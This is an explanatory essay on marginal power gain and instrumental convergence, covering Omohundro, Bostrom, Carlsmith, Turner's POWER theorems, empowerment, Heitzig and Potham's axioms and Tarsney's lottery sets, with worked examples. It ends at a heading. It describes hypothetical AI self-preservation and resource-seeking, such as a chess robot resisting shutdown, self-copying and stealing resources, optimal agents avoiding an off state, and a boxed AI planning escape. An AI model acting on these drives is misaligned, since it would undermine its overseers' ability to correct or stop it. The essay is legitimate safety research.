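# Marginal power gain: how much power an agent gains from acquiring a resource

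## Why AI systems are expected to acquire resources

Marginal power gain is how much an agent's power increases when it acquires one more resource and nothing else about it changes. Power here means the ability to achieve goals in general. A resource is anything an agent can hold or control and might use towards its goals, such as money, energy, computing power or a tool. Economists use "marginal" to describe the effect of one additional unit. For example, a second car usually adds less to what a household can do than the first did.

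Marginal power gain bears on a long-running argument in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The argument is that capable AI systems would try to acquire resources almost regardless of their goals, because resources help with nearly everything. But how much a resource helps a system depends on what the system can do with it, and the first versions of the argument differ greatly in how much attention they give to this.

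### Agents, goals and policies

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) describes an artificial agent roughly as an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A robot that moves chess pieces to win games is an agent in this sense, but a chess clock is not. In Tarsney's view, a language model on its own is hardly an agent, but it can serve as the core of one. A user states an objective, the model drafts a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and returns the results to the model.

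A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. For the chess robot, that might be winning games. An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues because it helps with something else. For example, the robot might keep its battery charged so that it can finish the game. Capabilities are the skills, knowledge or means of acting that an agent has, as distinct from the resources it holds. The robot's capabilities include its knowledge of openings and its skill at calculating ahead.

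A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it may meet; "exchange queens whenever ahead" is a fragment of one. To compare policies, decision theorists give every outcome a number, its utility, which is higher the more the agent values the outcome. The expected utility of a policy π is the average of these numbers, counting each outcome o in proportion to its probability under the policy:

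E[U | π] = Σₒ P(o | π) · U(o)

Suppose the robot values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0. A bold policy that wins 60% of games, draws 20% and loses 20% has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. A cautious policy that wins 50% and draws 50% has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so it is better by the robot's own values, even though it wins less often. Tarsney, like much of the literature, assumes that agents pick a policy with the highest expected utility. Tarsney admits that this assumption is substantive, but it restricts only how an agent pursues its goals, not what those goals are.

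### Different goals, the same resources

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include improving themselves, protecting themselves, protecting their goals from modification, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

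Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a presentation he gave in March 2008, he predicted that a powerful chess robot would resist attempts to switch it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, unless its designers took great care. The basic resources he had in mind are space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). More of them helps with almost all goals, he said, and nothing in the goal of playing chess gives the robot a reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

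Omohundro also expected such systems to behave like maximisers of expected utility, because other behaviour wastes resources. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles indefinitely without ending up better off by their own standards. Tarsney doubts that such arguments show that every highly optimised agent will maximise expected utility. However, the argument that AI systems will acquire resources does not depend on them, because it assumes only that an agent is reasonably good at finding means to its ends.

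*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument for self-protection to a single conditional: if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, then it should try to stay on. The parallel argument for resources is that if the robot's goal is to play good chess, and more resources lead to better chess, then it should try to get more resources. A robot that is off plainly cannot play, but whether more resources lead to better chess depends on the resources and on the robot. Extra processors help if its program can spread the search for good moves across them, while a tonne of steel does nothing for its chess unless it can sell the steel.

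Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Omohundro's general statement: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." The statement covers almost any goal but includes nothing about what the agent pursuing the goal is able to do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, could be combined with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, so knowing that a system is intelligent reveals little about its final goals. The instrumental convergence thesis still makes some prediction possible.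 It holds that achieving certain instrumental goals raises an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked calling these goals "drives" because the word suggests an urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, for example, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with most of their other aims.

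Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the thesis to argue that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating machine superintelligence. J. Dmitri Gallow and other philosophers have since disputed that inference.

Arbital offers a rough test for how wide a "wide range" of goals must be. Acquiring resources is instrumentally convergent if it is part of the best policy for at least 90% of a large collection of goals that can be written as short computer programs. The entry admits that this threshold is arbitrary. For example, a machine might be built to make paperclips or diamonds, and it would need matter and energy for its products. A machine built to keep a button pressed for as long as possible would need them to build a fortress around the button.

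The test refers to the best *findable* policy, meaning the best one that the agent could discover and carry out with its actual knowledge and computing power. It also compares policies with each other. For someone who wants to go to San Francisco, buying a $20,000 plane ticket is better than staying at home, but it is a poor policy when another seller charges $400. Similarly, acquiring a resource may help with a goal without being the best way to pursue it. According to Arbital's entry, an agent would use every joule of energy within reach if, for each plan open to it, there is another plan that uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility. An agent that wants paperclips but cannot turn the extra joule into more of them does not meet this condition.

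### Bostrom's condition about technology

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom's argument about resource acquisition depends on the technology an agent has for using resources. He notes that people accumulate far more than they need to live on, much of it for status and influence. But he rejects the inference that a superintelligence with no social world to compete in would stop at some modest level, perhaps with enough hardware to run its own mind. He replies that "the value of resources depends on the uses to which they can be put", which depend in turn on the available technology. "With mature technology", he then writes, time, space, matter and free energy "could be processed to serve almost any goal".

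Bostrom's claim is narrower than the idea that resources help with everything, because it depends on having the technology to process matter and energy in this way. He does not define "mature technology", but his examples are far beyond present engineering: molecular nanotechnology and von Neumann probes (spacecraft that repair and copy themselves). An agent with this technology could turn raw matter into living things, or into computers that run its mind faster and for longer. It could also build backup systems and defences, which would be useful whatever it was trying to protect.

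Bostrom also replies that expansion could take very little of an agent's resources. Once an agent can build a single self-copying probe, it can gradually settle a large part of the uninhabited universe using little more than the resources needed for one launch, so even resources of slight value are worth collecting. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to calculate better ways of running the planet and to fortify it. Bostrom extends the argument to an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. On this argument, an agent has reason to acquire a resource even when the marginal gain is tiny, as long as the gain exceeds what the agent gives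 up to get it.

Bostrom's conclusion about unlimited acquisition applies to what he calls a superintelligent singleton, an agent that has no significant rivals and can decide policy for the whole world. He says that agents without the technology to acquire resources efficiently, or to convert generic matter and energy into useful infrastructure, may often find it wasteful to put any resources into acquiring more. The same may be true of agents with equally powerful competitors, since a latecomer might find that others have already secured everything within reach. Similarly, he counts the effort of learning to use a technology, and of fitting it to whatever the agent already has, as part of what it takes to acquire it.

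Bostrom states instrumental convergence for a wide range of situations, but his argument for unlimited resource acquisition assumes a special case, an agent with no rivals and extremely advanced technology. For an agent with rivals or less advanced technology, his reasoning supports only the weaker claim that a resource is worth having so far as the agent has a use for it that justifies what it takes to acquire it.

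### From resources to power

As Tarsney points out, the word "power" has little explicit role in Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's 2012 paper. Later writers adopted it as the general term. It covers survival because an agent keeps at least some power to pursue its goals unless it is destroyed. According to Tarsney, it also covers resources, information and better reasoning, because each increases an agent's power to achieve its goals.

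Carlsmith (2021) made this idea central to his case for concern about AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He adopted the convergent goals from Bostrom's 2014 book, including self-preservation and resource acquisition, and presented each as promoting an agent's power. By power he meant, roughly, the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. He wrote that power is therefore extremely useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition".

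If power is whatever helps agents achieve their objectives, then power is useful by definition, but the definition doesn't establish whether a particular data centre or bank account gives power to a particular agent. Carlsmith describes instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, and he holds that money, material goods, computing power and energy are in fact useful for a very wide variety of objectives. On his account, what counts as a resource depends on the environment. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, for example, movable boxes and ramps are resources because what the players do with them affects who wins.

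Carlsmith also expects the pursuit of power to vary with the agent. He notes that most people would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque, but do not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company. He attributes the difference to how an agent's capabilities, objectives and circumstances combine, and says people are most likely to seek power when they can get, use and keep it without giving up much. When the resource is money, the ability to use it is the easiest of these conditions to overlook, because nearly everyone knows how to spend money, but many other resources are harder to use.

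Suppose two neighbours have no vehicle and can each walk to only one of four places. Reaching any of the other three takes both a truck, which is a resource, and the ability to drive, which is a capability. If the neighbour who cannot drive acquires a truck, she can still reach only the place within walking distance. If the neighbour who can drive acquires the same truck, she can reach three more places. The truck's effect differs between them even if they have the same final goals. Driving skill plays the role that technology plays in Bostrom's passage, where matter and energy serve almost any goal only if the agent can process them.

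The truck may still be useful to the person who cannot drive. She could sell it, hire a driver or take lessons, but then she depends on finding a buyer, finding a driver she can afford, or having time to learn. The power a resource adds depends on who acquires it and on their circumstances, so knowing only that she now owns a truck is not enough to tell how much better placed she is to achieve her goals.

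## Measuring power by what an agent can achieve on average

To calculate how much power the truck adds for each neighbour, we need a measure of power that covers many goals at once. The best-known one comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It is the average, over every goal an agent might have, of how well the agent could do from its present situation if it acted perfectly.

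### Markov decision processes

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each step the agent is in some state s, a complete description of its situation, and picks an action. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function G represents a goal by assigning a number to every state, and the agent does well if it spends its time in states with high numbers.

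The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its face value. At γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step from now and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps from now. The value of a policy π, starting from state s, is the expected sum of its discounted rewards:

V^π_G(s, γ) = E[G(s₀) + γ·G(s₁) + γ²·G(s₂) + …], where s₀ = s

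The optimal value, V*_G(s, γ), is the highest value that any policy achieves from s.

In the truck example, the state records where a person is, whether she has a truck and whether she can drive. Choosing to drive to a far place moves her there only if she has a truck and can drive. The modeler has to specify this rule because the mathematics doesn't determine who can use a truck.

### The POWER formula

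Turner and colleagues call their measure POWER, in capitals:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{G∼D}[V*_G(s, γ) − G(s)]

D is a probability distribution over reward functions, so it describes which goals the agent might have and how likely each is. E_{G∼D} means the average over goals G drawn from D. For each goal, the formula subtracts G(s), the reward for starting in state s, from the optimal value at s, because the agent doesn't control where it starts.

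The fraction (1 − γ)/γ keeps POWER on the same scale as the rewards. After G(s) is subtracted, the remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), a sum that grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted sum into a weighted average of future rewards, so if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent stuck forever in one state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If the agent can stay in the first state or visit the second, but must return after each visit, it can spend at most half its time in the second state. Its POWER is then about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

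The stuck agent controls nothing, but its POWER is still 1/2 because its situation happens to suit some goals well. This makes POWER a slightly odd measure of control. The problem matters less when comparing two situations, since what the agent would get by luck in both cancels out.

### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues wanted to know when states with more options have more POWER, and when most goals favour moving towards such states. They define "most" in an unusual way, by taking any distribution D and considering every way of reshuffling which states get which rewards. One state has more POWER than another "for most" distributions if at least as many of these reshufflings give it more POWER than the other state as give it less.

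The first result compares two states, one of which offers a copy of the other's useful options and possibly more. The state with the larger set has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. To prove this, take any distribution that gives more POWER to the state with fewer options. Swapping the rewards of matching states produces a distribution with the opposite ranking, so distributions that favour the smaller set can't be the majority. A second result uses the same reasoning to show that, under similar conditions, an action that keeps more options open tends to lead to more POWER and to be optimal.

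A third result is that agents that care only about their long-run average reward tend to end up in larger sets of final situations. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost stays on the "game over" screen permanently, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other final situations. Surviving is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues draw the same conclusion about an AI agent that its designers can switch off, as long as the agent can never leave the off state.

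These results hold for perfectly optimal policies in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can see the whole state. The environment must also have a symmetry that makes one set of options a copy of part of another. Turner and colleagues point out that real tasks often hide information from the agent, that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. They conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to seek power by gathering resources at other agents' expense.

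The theorems describe what follows from having a larger set of options, but they do not identify which objects are resources. The first result applies to the neighbour who can drive, because a truck enlarges that neighbour's set of options. It implies nothing about whether the neighbour who cannot drive should want a truck, because her set is the same with or without one.

A state with more POWER is not always worth visiting either. Alexander Turner, the paper's first author, writes online as TurnTrout. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout (2019) corrected his earlier reading of the theorems with an example about careers. A school leaver can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Trade school graduates can still go to college afterwards, so trade school leaves all three careers open and gives more power. But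 if every career is equally likely to be the best, going straight to college is optimal two times out of three. In the paper's formal counterexample, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of goals. Acquiring a resource can likewise increase an agent's power and still not be worth the detour.

### Marginal power gain as a difference in POWER

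One can construct marginal power gain from this measure by subtraction, although this is a construction on top of POWER and not a definition that Turner and colleagues give. Let s(R, C) be the state of an agent with resources R and capabilities C, and let its power P(R, C) be the POWER of that state. The marginal power gain from a further resource r is then:

Δ(r | R, C) = POWER_D(s(R with r, C), γ) − POWER_D(s(R, C), γ)

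The paper's closest equivalent to marginal power gain is a rule that one action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER after it is at least as high. This rule covers all of an action's effects, not only the added resource. For example, buying a truck uses up money, so the purchase could reduce a person's POWER even though the truck itself has a positive marginal gain.

Turner had earlier used a similar comparison to make AI systems more cautious, in a method called attainable utility preservation, which he developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. As he describes it in an interview on the podcast AXRP, the system receives a task and a penalty that grows with how much each action changes its ability to pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In one experiment, an agent could reach its destination by pushing a box irreversibly into a corner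 or by taking a slightly longer route around the box. The penalty favours the longer route because a box stuck in the corner is no longer available for other goals. Marginal power gain also depends on a difference in what an agent can achieve across many goals, but it compares having a resource with not having it, rather than acting with doing nothing.

Under POWER, the gain from a resource cannot be negative if the agent is free to ignore it. The agent can still do everything it could do before, and an optimal agent never does worse with more policies to choose from. A resource that restricts its owner can reduce POWER, as it would if the neighbour who cannot drive acquired a truck that blocked the only footpath.

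The gain can also be close to zero if the agent could easily have got the resource anyway. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, and rewards are between 0 and 1, then the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. For example, if a driver can collect a truck from a shared garage in one step and return it in one step, already having the truck adds at most 0.01 to POWER at γ = 0.99. After a short talk by Turner, Rob Miles raised the same issue about an AI system confined to a box. If the system already has a good plan for getting out, it seems to have the power it would gain by leaving. Turner agreed that this is a serious difficulty for measures based on optimal value. To isolate the truck's contribution, the calculation below assumes that a neighbour without a truck cannot get one.

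### The truck example in numbers

Suppose each neighbour goes to one of the four places in a single step and stays there. POWER is then the expected value of the best place within reach, at any discount rate. Let n be the number of places within reach, which is one on foot and four with a truck.

In the first distribution, exactly one of the four places is worth 1 to the agent and the others are worth 0, with each place equally likely to be the valuable one. The agent gets 1 if it can reach the valuable place and 0 otherwise, so an agent that can reach n places has power n/4. On foot, its power is 0.25. The truck adds 0.75 for the neighbour who can drive and nothing for the one who cannot.

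If each place instead has an independent random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the best of n reachable places is worth n/(n + 1) on average, because the probability that all n are worth less than x is xⁿ. Power is therefore 1/2 on foot and 4/5 with all four places in reach. The truck again adds nothing without the skill, but with the skill it now adds only 0.3.

| Situation | Places within reach | Power if exactly one place is worth 1 | Power if values are independent and uniform |
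|---|---|---|---|
| No truck | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Truck, cannot drive | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Truck, can drive | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The two distributions also differ in how much each additional place adds. When only one place is valuable, the second, third and fourth places each add 0.25. When the values are uniform, the second adds about 0.17, the third about 0.08 and the fourth 0.05, because an agent with several places to choose from probably has a good one already.

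### The choice of goal distribution

The gain is more than twice as large in one calculation as in the other, even though the agent, the truck and the four places are the same. Under other distributions, it can be as high as 1 or as low as 0. The truck adds 1 for a driver if the valuable place is always one of the three far ones, and 0 even for an excellent driver if the agent cares only about the place within walking distance. For the neighbour who cannot drive, the gain is 0 under every distribution over the four places, because the truck doesn't change what she can do with them.

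The researcher Habryka made this objection in general form after TurnTrout's talk. Averaging over goals requires a measure, a rule for how much weight each goal gets, and it seemed to Habryka that power appears only under a very specific measure. Someone who sampled only strange goals, such as being unable to do things, would find agents that wanted only to shut themselves off. TurnTrout replied that he assumes a system with finitely many states and either takes the least informative distribution over reward functions or draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution. He thought this was neutral enough to recover the normal notion of power without knowing much about which goals are reasonable. He accepted that it is unclear what the least informative distribution would be over the infinitely many possible utility functions, and said that his theorems cover only the finite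 case.

The theorems in the paper go further than that reply because they do not require independent rewards. The paper even includes a case like Habryka's, in which a distribution puts all the reward on the shutdown state and so gives that state the highest POWER. The result about reshuffling still holds, because only one of the ways to assign that reward to a state favours shutdown. But counting every reshuffling equally is itself a choice of measure, and the paper acknowledges that people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. AI designers, for instance, usually try to specify good ones.

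Even if one accepts the reshuffling argument, it supports only a ranking. It can show that a driver with a truck tends to have more POWER than a driver without one, but not whether the truck adds 0.75 or 0.3. Someone deciding whether a resource is worth acquiring needs to know the size of the gain, and calculating that requires an assumption about goals.

Even if one assumes uniform values for every state, the result depends on how finely one divides the world into states. Suppose the place within walking distance is a town, and the model lists ten spots in it as separate states, each with its own random value. Power on foot is then 10/11 and power with the truck is 13/14, so the truck adds only about 0.02, although neither the town nor the truck has changed. One way to avoid such assumptions is to compare the sets of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that agents can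 bring about, without averaging over goals.

### Empowerment

An older measure also does without a distribution over goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to explain how organisms might behave sensibly without a specific task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the largest amount of information that an agent could send from its actuators, the parts it acts with, through the environment to its own sensors. If A is a sequence of n actions and S is what the agent senses afterwards, then:

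Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

The term I(A; S) is mutual information, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later sensor reading. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to distinguish between two equally likely possibilities. The maximum is taken over every probability distribution p(a) the agent could use to choose its action sequence, because empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it actually does.

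*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the two simplest cases. An agent whose actions change nothing has zero bits of empowerment, and an agent that can reliably bring about any one of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits. An agent that goes from 4 reachable states to 16 therefore gains 2 bits, from 2 to 4. In the truck example, a driver goes from one reachable place to four and also gains 2 bits, while the neighbour who cannot drive stays at zero.

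Research on empowerment comes close to addressing marginal gain directly. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), opens with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would prefer to own one, even with no bottle to open, and they don't decide this by imagining their whole lives with and without one. Salge and colleagues suggest that people rely on a general sense of being prepared, which empowerment could make precise.

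An object adds to an agent's empowerment only if the agent can do something with it and sense the result. Klyubin and colleagues describe a simple grid world in which empowerment grows slowly as the agent looks more steps ahead, then jumps once an object it can manipulate comes within range. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) considers a robot that can push the box next to it but cannot sense the box's position, so the box adds nothing to its empowerment. POWER does not require the agent to sense the result, since a goal about the box's position could be met whether or not the robot could tell.

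Because empowerment ignores goals, it counts every distinguishable difference equally. Suppose the driver's truck has a radio with four stations, and she can leave it playing on any of them wherever she parks. She can now reach 16 distinguishable states instead of 4, so the radio adds 2 bits, as much as the truck did. If her goals concern only which place she reaches, the radio adds nothing to her POWER. If every combination of place and station has an independent uniform value, the radio adds 0.14, less than half of the truck's 0.3.

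The usual remedy is to restrict what the agent senses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that an agent need not care about its entire future state, and uses a sensor that registers only the parts the agent seeks to control. If the sensor registers place but not sound, the gain from the radio is zero. But someone has to decide which differences matter, which is much like choosing a distribution over goals.

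Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment requires choosing an arbitrary number of steps to look ahead. In an example they construct, the result keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. They also describe two states with equal empowerment, although only one lets the agent choose an intermediate stop and a final destination independently. POWER differs between the states because it counts rewards along the whole route. They grant that a modified version of empowerment might handle both cases.

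Neither measure accounts for an agent's skill by itself. Klyubin and colleagues compare calculating empowerment to removing the agent's controller and studying the body that remains. The neighbour who cannot drive is still physically able to move the pedals and the wheel in the right order, so if the model lists her muscle movements as her actions, the truck gives her as much empowerment as it gives the driver. POWER has the same problem because it is calculated from the best possible policy, even if the agent could never find it. The zeros in the truck example appear only because the model treats driving as a single action that the neighbour cannot perform.

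### Axioms for individual power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) starts from conditions that a measure of power should satisfy and works out which formulas meet them, whereas Turner and colleagues start from a formula. Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to protect and increase human power, and they object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of achieving goals.

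For Heitzig and Potham, a goal is a set of states in which the person counts as having got what she wanted. For each goal g they calculate q_g, the probability that she attains it, discounted for delay. This calculation uses a model of how people actually behave when they pursue a goal, mistakes included. Their measure of individual power combines these numbers:

I = log₂ Σ_g (q_g)^ζ, with ζ greater than 1

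The axioms determine the form of the equation. The first few require that all goals count equally, that power rises whenever a goal becomes more attainable, and that goals with unchanged prospects don't affect a comparison. Together with an axiom about unreachable goals, they imply that power depends on a sum with one term for each goal. A preference for reliability and a condition about delay then make each term q_g raised to an exponent above 1. The logarithm comes from a final axiom, which requires that power in two unconnected parts of life add up. If a person can attain any one of k goals for certain, her power is log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. If the four places are the only goals, the truck adds 2 bits for the driver and none for the other neighbour.

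According to the axiom about unreachable goals, adding a goal the person has no chance of attaining leaves her power unchanged. An average over goals can violate this. Suppose we add a fifth place that nobody can reach, and exactly one of the five is worth 1. A driver's power is now 4/5 with the truck and 1/5 on foot, so the truck adds 0.6 instead of the earlier 0.75. The average with independent uniform values satisfies the axiom because it depends only on the best place within reach. The axiom seems right for judging what a resource adds, because a truck shouldn't become less useful when an unreachable place is added to the list of goals.

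Under the reliability axiom, a person's power goes up if she becomes less likely to attain the less attainable of two goals and more likely, by the same amount, to attain the other. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. Someone who is sure to attain one of two goals and has no chance of the other then has 0 bits of power, while someone with an even chance of each has −1 bit. If only one of the two goals matters, and each is equally likely to be that goal, an average over goals gives both people the same score of 1/2.

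Suppose that the driver's truck starts only half the time and takes her nowhere when it fails. If exactly one of the four places is valuable, the truck's contribution to her average falls by half, from 0.75 to 0.375. In Heitzig and Potham's measure with ζ = 2, the sum is 1 for the near place plus 1/4 for each of the three far ones, or 1.75, which is about 0.81 bits. The truck's contribution therefore falls by about 60% from its original 2 bits. Someone who has to catch a flight might accept this larger penalty for unreliability, but someone who can try again tomorrow has less reason to.

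Because the measure accounts for people's mistakes, more options can reduce power. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is four times as likely to pick the option that achieves her goal as to pick any particular other one. She picks correctly 57% of the time with 4 options and 21% of the time with 16. With ζ = 2, her power falls from about 0.39 bits to about −0.50 bits, even though her empowerment rises by 2 bits. Her power is highest with three options. A resource that multiplies the options of someone who already struggles to choose among them would thus have a negative marginal gain. Under POWER, the gain is never negative when the agent can ignore the resource.

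The results still depend on which goals are listed. Heitzig and Potham warn that the measure becomes distorted if some kinds of goal appear in many more variations than others, or if some are much broader. As an alternative, they consider making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a separate list. Under that rule, if a modeller divides the nearby town into ten spots, the neighbour on foot can still reach ten goals instead of one, and a truck that takes her to three more places adds only about 0.4 bits.

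## Measuring power by the range of outcomes an agent can bring about

POWER, empowerment, and Heitzig and Potham's measure each reduce an agent's situation to a number. Tarsney instead compares the sets of outcomes and probabilities that an agent could bring about in two situations, and asks whether an agent with unknown goals would be more likely to choose the larger set.

### Decision trees and lotteries

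Tarsney represents a situation as a finite decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance determines the branch with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. There are at least three possible outcomes.

Each policy the agent could follow produces a lottery, a probability distribution over final outcomes. L(t) is the set of all lotteries available in tree t. In the truck example, a neighbour on foot has only one lottery, in which she is certain to end up at the near place. A driver can reach any of the four places with certainty. She can also choose between them at random, which gives her every possible mixture.

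The agent again picks the option with the highest expected utility, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1. Unlike the agents in Turner and colleagues' model, it can value final outcomes in any way, so Tarsney's results cover goals that cannot be written as a sum of rewards over time.

With three outcomes, the possible lotteries form a triangle. Each corner is a lottery that gives one outcome for certain, and the centre gives all three equal chances. The lotteries available to an agent form a region of the triangle with no holes or dents, because an agent that can reach two lotteries can randomise between them to reach any point on the line joining them. Expected utility rises at a constant rate across the triangle, in a direction that depends on the agent's goals, and the agent chooses the point in its region furthest in that direction.

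### Random agents

Tarsney expresses ignorance about an agent's goals by supposing that its utility function comes from a probability distribution that satisfies three conditions. The distribution is symmetric, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely. It is regular, meaning that it gives some probability to every region of utility functions with non-zero volume, so it doesn't rule out any kind of goal. It also gives zero probability to utility functions that value all outcomes equally, since a system with no preferences hardly counts as an agent.

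A random agent has a utility function drawn from some distribution of this kind and chooses at random between options it values equally. Tarsney does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent or uniform.

He then defines three grades of instrumental convergence for a ranking of decision trees. Suppose a random agent must choose between a higher-ranked tree and a lower-ranked one:

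- The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked tree as the other.
- It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked tree.
- It is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher-ranked tree with probability 1.

In each case the claim must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

### Larger sets of lotteries

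The simplest way to rank trees by power is inclusion, where tree t gives more power than tree t′ if L(t) contains every lottery in L(t′) and at least one more. According to Proposition 1, this ranking is strictly convergent but not absolutely convergent.

An agent that chooses t can still have whatever it liked best in t′, so it never does worse. To show that some agents do better, Tarsney takes a lottery that is available only in t. Because L(t′) is convex, a straight line can separate this lottery from all of L(t′). An agent whose expected utility is higher on the lottery's side of that line prefers the lottery to everything in t′. So do all agents with slightly different utilities, and regularity gives this group a positive probability. The remaining agents are indifferent and choose t half the time, so overall t is chosen more often than t′.

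Interiority is a more demanding relation, which requires L(t′) to lie inside L(t) without touching its boundary. Proposition 2 states that this ranking is absolutely convergent. Because L(t) includes lotteries in every direction around the agent's favourite lottery in t′, the agent can improve on that favourite by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Every agent that doesn't value all outcomes equally therefore chooses t.

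### Three resources

Suppose a council will build a library in one of three towns, A, B or C, each with a 1/3 chance. An agent cares which town gets the library but has no influence over the decision. Someone offers the agent one of three resources, free of charge.

If an agent acquires an encrypted report that it cannot open, the set of lotteries available to it does not change. Whatever its goals are, the agent is indifferent between taking the report and leaving it, so a random agent takes it half the time.

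A readable report that compares only A and B, in A's favour, lets the agent shift up to 0.3 of probability from B to A. This expands the set in one direction. If exact ties in utility have probability zero, then by symmetry, half of all random agents prefer A to B, and these agents take the report. The other half would not use it, so they are indifferent and take it half the time. The total is 1/2 + 1/4, or three quarters. The share falls towards one half as ties become more common. For example, it is 70% if a fifth of agents value A and B equally.

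An advertising budget lets the agent shift up to 0.3 of probability from any town to any other. This expands in every direction the set of probability distributions over towns that the agent can bring about, and an agent with randomly chosen goals always acquires the budget.

Suppose that acquiring any of these resources lowers the agent's utility by 0.03. Indifferent agents now decline instead of tossing a coin, because taking a resource they would not use leaves them worse off, so nobody takes the encrypted report. Agents that prefer B decline the readable report. So do agents that prefer A only slightly, since a shift of 0.3 gains them more than 0.03 only if A's utility exceeds B's by more than 0.1. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, about 40% of agents still take the readable report, and about 97% take the advertising budget.

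| Resource | Share taking it when free | Share taking it at a cost of 0.03 | Average gain in expected utility before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted report | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Report favouring A over B | 75% | 40% | 0.05 |
| Advertising budget | 100% | 97% | 0.15 |

As the cost shrinks towards zero, the three shares approach 0%, 50% and 100%. The 50% for a free encrypted report therefore comes only from the coin toss Tarsney uses to settle ties, and is not evidence that agents have any reason to acquire resources they cannot use.

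Even absolute convergence does not imply that a resource adds much power. If the advertising budget could shift only 0.003 of probability, every random agent would still take it for free, but none would give up 0.03 for it. Tarsney makes a similar point about risk. An agent can stay in its present position, or accept a probability p of a bad outcome in return for a chance of a more powerful position. If the new position ranks higher by interiority, every agent with a preference accepts the risk when p is small enough. The largest risk an agent would accept depends on the gain. Suppose the agent values the towns at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the bad outcome is a library in its least favourite town. The original budget raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8, so it would accept a risk of up to 37.5% for that budget, but only about 0.6% for the tiny one.

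The truck example illustrates the difference between inclusion and interiority. The truck doesn't change the set of lotteries available to the neighbour who cannot drive, so a random agent in her position takes it half the time. In the position of the neighbour who can drive, three quarters of random agents prefer one of the far places and take the truck. The remaining quarter prefer the near place, which they can already reach for certain, so they take the truck half the time. Overall, a random agent who can drive takes the truck seven eighths of the time. The truck doesn't help a driver with every goal, and any small cost would deter the agents who prefer the near place.

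### Which resources help with every goal

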